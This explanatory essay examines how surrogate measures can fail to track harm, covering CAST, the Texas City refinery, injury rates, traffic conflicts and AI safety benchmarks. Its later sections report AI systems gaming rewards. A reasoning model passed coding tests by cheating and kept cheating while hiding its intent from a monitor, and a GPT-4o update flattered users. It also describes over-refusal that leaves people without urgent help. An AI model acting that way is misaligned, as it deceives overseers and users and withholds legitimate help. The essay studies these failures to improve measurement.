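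The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known example of a surrogate measure failing. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats died more often than other survivors, and that several drugs suppressed those beats. Many prescribed the drugs on the assumption that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. CAST tested that assumption by giving patients either a drug or a placebo. It enrolled only patients whose irregular beats had already responded to a drug in a preliminary phase, so the treatment had succeeded on the surrogate before the main comparison began.

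The final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, appeared in 1991. The drugs removed a warning sign but more than doubled the risk of death. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythms, but there were 43 such deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

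Prentice's criterion would have ruled out this surrogate, but few surrogates could pass it. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a "very high, and probably unrealistic standard". *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 guideline for planning trials, describes it as important as a concept but of limited use in practice. A surrogate may also pass for one treatment and fail for another, so a marker that works for one class of drug needs to be checked again for another.

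A surrogate can appear to meet Prentice's last condition on weak evidence. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* examined whether progression-free survival at two or three years could replace overall survival at five years. Once the researchers allowed for progression, the treatment had no statistically significant further effect on survival, and they concluded that the surrogate met the condition. But a small trial can easily miss a real effect, so a non-significant result does not show that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on survival.

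The SPIRIT-Surrogate guideline also describes a later approach, principal stratification, which compares what would happen to the same people with and without the treatment. One requirement is that the treatment changes the outcome only in people whose surrogate it also changes. CAST's drugs would probably fail this test too, since they seem to have killed some patients by disturbing the heart's rhythm directly.

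### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. In July 2004, the site's managers had shown the head of BP's refining business a "best ever" rate of recordable injuries. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 might also be the best ever.

The injury rate had a sensible denominator, hours worked, but it mostly measured personal safety, which is protection from slips, falls and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety is the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions through sound equipment, inspection and training. A refinery can improve personal safety by handing out better gloves and enforcing seat belt use while its pipes corrode and make a leak or fire more likely.

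The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) found many signs that process safety was getting worse. Incidents in which material escaped from the equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same period, the share of process safety tasks completed on time fell from 95% to 79%. Two accidents killed three workers in 2004, the first two months before managers presented the record injury rate. In its business plan for 2005, the refinery warned that the site would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

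BP's executives had considered intervening at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. The surrogate measure therefore failed to show the danger and also gave them a reason to ignore other warnings.

After the explosion, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel. The panel reviewed safety management at all five of BP's US refineries but did not investigate the explosion itself. It concluded that BP had wrongly taken falling injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety, which created "a false sense of confidence". Other companies used injury rates in the same way.

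The panel told BP to track leading indicators, such as overdue inspections, alongside lagging ones, such as leaks, rather than wait to count explosions. These indicators are also surrogates, but they measure problems that can lead to an explosion, unlike injuries such as a sprained ankle.

### A statistical test of the recordable injury rate

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, tested whether the injury rate is a good measure even of ordinary workplace safety. The total recordable incident rate (TRIR), which US companies have used for about 50 years, is:

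TRIR = recordable incidents × 200,000 / hours worked

An incident is recordable if, for example, it requires more than first aid or keeps someone off work, and a cut that needs four stitches counts the same as a death. TRIR is the number of recordable incidents per 200,000 hours worked, which is about a year's work for 100 people, so a TRIR of 1 means roughly 1% of workers have a recordable incident each year.

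The researchers first asked how precise the rate is. A company with one incident in 200,000 hours has a TRIR of 1.00, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 5.66. Measuring a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 would take about 300 million hours, the yearly work of 150,000 people. Yet companies often report TRIR to two decimal places, and clients use it to choose contractors.

In one of their examples, a company has seven incidents in 980,000 hours, a TRIR of 1.4, and a larger company has 24 in 6 million hours, a TRIR of 0.8. The larger company looks nearly twice as safe, but if both had the same true rate, the smaller one would do at least this badly about one time in seven.

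They then analysed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. Their models, fitted to past rates, predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials, so they described TRIR as 96% to 98% random. Past rates predicted future ones reasonably well only with more than 100 months of data. They also found no association between a company's TRIR and its deaths, which contradicts the old belief that minor and fatal accidents share the same causes and occur in fixed proportions.

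The precision argument is solid because it depends only on the arithmetic of rare events. The other findings call for more caution. A model's failure to predict a rate does not prove that the rate is random, since a better model might predict it. Deaths are so rare that ten companies may have had too few to reveal a moderate association. The article also says its data cover 3.26 trillion hours of work, which over 15 years would require about 109 million full-time workers. This is impossible for ten construction companies, and the true total may have been in the billions.

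The injury rate at Texas City was the wrong measure, since even a perfectly precise one would not have reflected the danger of an explosion. TRIR illustrates a separate problem, noise, which can make even a measure of the right thing unusable. Hallowell's group has since worked on replacements, which CSRA's *Alternatives to TRIR* lists. One assesses whether workers have adequate protection from high-energy hazards, the kind most likely to kill. Every site visit provides data for it, even if nobody has been hurt.

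### Near-collisions

Traffic engineers use near-collisions as a surrogate for crashes, and they have been able to check it. A typical intersection has only a few crashes a year but many close calls every day. One common measure of a close call is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. For one car following another, it is:

time to collision = gap / (speed of rear car − speed of front car)

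If the rear car is 20 metres behind and travelling at 15 metres per second, and the front car is travelling at 10, the time to collision is four seconds. Engineers count an encounter as a conflict when the time falls below a threshold, often 1.5 seconds.

Time to collision misses some dangerous situations. If two cars travel three metres apart at the same high speed, their time to collision is undefined because the gap is not closing, but the rear driver could not stop in time if the front one braked. Engineers therefore combine it with other measures, such as post-encroachment time, which is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it.

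Crashes are common enough, and police record enough of them, for researchers to test these measures. In a 2008 study for the US Federal Highway Administration, Gettman and colleagues simulated traffic at 83 intersections in British Columbia and compared the number of conflicts with the real crash records. The simulated conflicts explained about 41% of the variation in crashes, which made them useful but weaker predictors than traffic volume alone, which explained about 68%. Crashes rose with roughly the 1.4th power of conflicts, so halving the conflicts would cut crashes by about 63%. Even a surrogate that tracks harm need not be proportional to it.

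Observation of real drivers gives similar support. The 100-Car study fitted cars with cameras and sensors and recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Guo and colleagues found in 2010 that drivers with more near-crashes also tended to have more crashes. Because there were 11 times as many near-crashes as crashes, they gave more precise estimates of how much different factors add to the risk of driving, but those estimates tended to be too low.

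These studies show that conflicts and crashes occur in the same places and to the same drivers. Similarly, patients who had more of the irregular heartbeats studied in CAST died more often. But to meet Prentice's criterion, changing the surrogate must change the outcome. Sacchi, Sayed and deLeur came closer to testing this in 2013, when they studied a redesign of right-turn lanes in a Canadian city. The fall in crashes was similar to the fall in conflicts that an earlier study had measured on video. That is good evidence for using conflicts to judge this kind of redesign, but much weaker evidence for using them to judge self-driving cars, which may brake and steer in ways that disrupt the usual link between conflicts and crashes.

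### Refusals, successful attacks and toxicity scores

AI developers have no equivalent of police crash records, so almost nobody has checked developers' surrogate measures against harm. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which a set of prompts stands in for an idea such as safety, and a score stands in for the model's behaviour on those prompts. Only 79 of the benchmarks (38%) based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

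The refusal rate shows how a surrogate can fail Prentice's criterion. Suppose a developer retrains a model so that it refuses 90% of dangerous requests instead of 80%. The table shows two possible results, assuming that refusals cause no harm.

| | Before retraining | After, version A | After, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Answers that lead to harm | 10% | 10% | 25% |
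| Harms per 1,000 requests | 20 | 10 | 25 |

In version A, retraining affects harm only by changing how often the model refuses, and harm halves. In version B, the refusal rate improves by the same amount, but the model is also more capable, so the answers it does give are more useful to criminals and harm rises by a quarter. A benchmark that records only refusals would show the same improvement for both versions.

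Refusals can also cause harm. A person who asks about the signs of an overdose may need an answer urgently, but a refusal would count as a success on many tests.

An attack success rate is closer to harm than a refusal rate is, because it measures what the model produces. But a successful attack doesn't necessarily harm anyone. Yu and colleagues estimate the yearly cost of legal action when a model reproduces copyrighted text. They start from a 0.6% failure rate for GPT-4 Turbo on copyright prompts in HarmBench. They assume that about 1% of queries are relevant attacks, that 0.2% of failures lead to legal action, that a medium-sized service receives 3.6 million queries a year, and that each case costs about $31,600. Multiplying these gives about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

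They offer this only as a rough illustration, and the estimate for legal action could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But the calculation makes the assumptions explicit. Halving the attack success rate halves the expected cost only if everything else stays the same, and the saving disappears if attackers respond by trying twice as often.

The scale of toxicity scores also has no fixed meaning. Yu and colleagues point out that cutting a score from 0.48 to 0.23 does not necessarily halve users' exposure to harm. Suppose 90 of 100 responses are mildly rude and score 0.45, and the other ten are threats that score 0.75, giving an average of 0.48. The developer could lower the average to 0.23 by making the rude responses polite enough to score 0.17 and leaving the threats unchanged. If the threats caused all the harm, users would still be exposed to the same amount of it.

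Grading responses by severity would help, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks do so, and 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-fail proportions. Of the 36, 14 give a principled reason for their severity levels. The other 22 rely on the judgement of the researchers or of a language model, or give no reason.

A pass-fail rate can hide differences in potential harm, as in Yu and colleagues' trial benchmark of chatbot conversations with American teenagers about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. The researchers also estimated each model's burden of potential harm by weighting each response's shortcomings by the severity of the situation, then multiplying the result by the number of conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol's burden was about 14 times as high because far more teenagers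 use ChatGPT. Per conversation, however, Claude Sonnet 5's burden was higher according to the published figures, at about 0.5 compared with 0.34.

The burden is itself a surrogate, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not estimate clinical harm. A language model graded the responses, and its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of a sample of 30.

### When the measure becomes a target

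A surrogate that tracks harm when nobody is trying to improve it may stop doing so once people are rewarded for improving it, which economists call Goodhart's law. Before the attack success rate becomes a target, a developer that takes safety seriously will tend to have both a low rate and few real incidents, so the two go together. Once it is a target, developers are rewarded for anything that lowers it, whether or not real incidents also fall. If one week of training on prompts like those in the benchmark improves the score as much as six months of work on robustness, a team with a deadline will be tempted to do the training instead.

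At Texas City, the injury rate counted towards bonuses and managers' careers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes an internal investigation of a 2004 fire, which found that the site's incentives "may encourage hiding mistakes". According to the 2005 business plan, fear of the consequences kept people from reporting every incident. After BP dropped the completion of process safety tasks from its bonus formula in 2003, managers put their effort into what it still rewarded, and the manager responsible said that the completion rate had fallen.

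Training an AI model applies the same pressure far more intensely, because it repeatedly adjusts the model to improve a score. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment on a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote out its plan to cheat in its reasoning, where a second model could flag it. When the researchers used these flags as a penalty in training, the model stopped writing about cheating but continued to cheat. The second model missed much of this cheating, so a falling flag rate was no longer a reliable sign of improvement.

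A similar problem reached the public a month later, on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ratings are a reasonable surrogate for helpfulness because people tend to like useful answers, but people also like praise and agreement. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery.

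A targeted measure still works well when the easiest way to improve the score is to reduce the harm. For example, it would be hard for a refinery to lower its leak count without preventing leaks if someone independent does the counting. Keeping some test prompts and monitors out of an AI model's training serves the same purpose as the independent counter.

### The case for imperfect surrogates

Without surrogates, there would often be no evidence when it is needed. A developer has to decide whether to release a model before the public has used it, so there is no record of harm yet. Some harms, such as a chatbot's effect on a child's development, take years to appear. Even when harm has occurred, its cause may be unclear. If a man follows a chatbot's diet plan and has a heart attack, nobody can be sure he would otherwise have stayed well.

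People can also die while regulators wait for certainty. In the 1990s, regulators approved HIV drugs based on blood tests, before anyone knew how much longer patients would live. Many patients would have died during longer trials, and the drugs turned out to work. CAST shows the danger of trusting a surrogate, but a rule against all surrogates would have kept those drugs from people who needed them.

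Surrogates also make changes detectable much sooner. Suppose a service causes one serious injury a month and a faulty update doubles the rate. A test that counts only injuries and limits false alarms to 5% needs about nine months of data to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If near-misses are 100 times as common and also double, the same test applied to near-misses needs less than three days.

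A surrogate can reveal a change in the rate of harm without measuring the level accurately. If a judge catches only 40% of harmful responses and has no false alarms, a rise in the true rate from 1% to 2% will appear as a rise from 0.4% to 0.8%. Both measured rates are too low, but they still show the doubling. For detecting such changes, keeping the prompts, judge and settings the same matters more than getting the level right.

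The Texas City case supports this defence as well as the criticism. BP collected a surrogate measure, the count of leaks, and its 52% rise in two years was a correct warning, but the company didn't act on it. Although the count was far from a perfect measure of explosion risk, managers who watched it would have had good reason to worry.

However, measuring a surrogate consistently helps detect only the changes that affect it. BP also measured injuries consistently, and the rate improved while the refinery deteriorated. An increase in a surrogate is therefore worth investigating, but a steady or falling level is reassuring only if someone has shown that the harm in question would affect it.

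### Evidence that would validate an AI surrogate

The simplest check is whether models with worse scores cause more harm in use. This resembles comparing traffic conflicts with crashes across intersections, and it has the same weakness because models, like intersections, differ in many other ways. A high score may only reflect greater capability, as in safetywashing.

Experiments would be more convincing. Suppose a company has a defence against prompt injection and wants to know whether attack success rate is a valid surrogate for data theft. It could turn the defence on for a random half of its users and compare the attack success rate and the number of confirmed thefts between the two halves. If it repeated this with a dozen defences, it could see whether those that lowered the attack success rate most also prevented the most theft. A defence that lowered one but not the other would count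 against the surrogate.

Such experiments need a lot of traffic. If thefts occur in one of every 100,000 sessions, detecting a defence that halves them takes nearly 5 million sessions in each group. Large services have that many, but a small developer would have to pool data with others. The company would also need to confirm thefts without relying on the judge that scored the attacks, or the two measures could agree simply because they shared the same errors.

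OpenAI carried out part of this programme when it compared its deployment-simulation forecasts with flagged responses after release. A flagged response is a closer surrogate for harm than a test score, but nobody tracked what happened to the users.

For the worst harms, such as a biological weapons attack, no company could or should collect enough cases to validate a score. Researchers can test the links between the score and the harm one at a time. They could ask whether the answers that a judge marks as dangerous are technically correct, whether novices with access to those answers do better at safe laboratory tasks that require similar skills, and whether the remaining obstacles would still stop them. A score can overstate or understate a model's danger if it doesn't reflect how much the model helps novices. Researchers need to retest each link when a new kind of model or safeguard appears,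 because a surrogate that works for one intervention can fail for the next.
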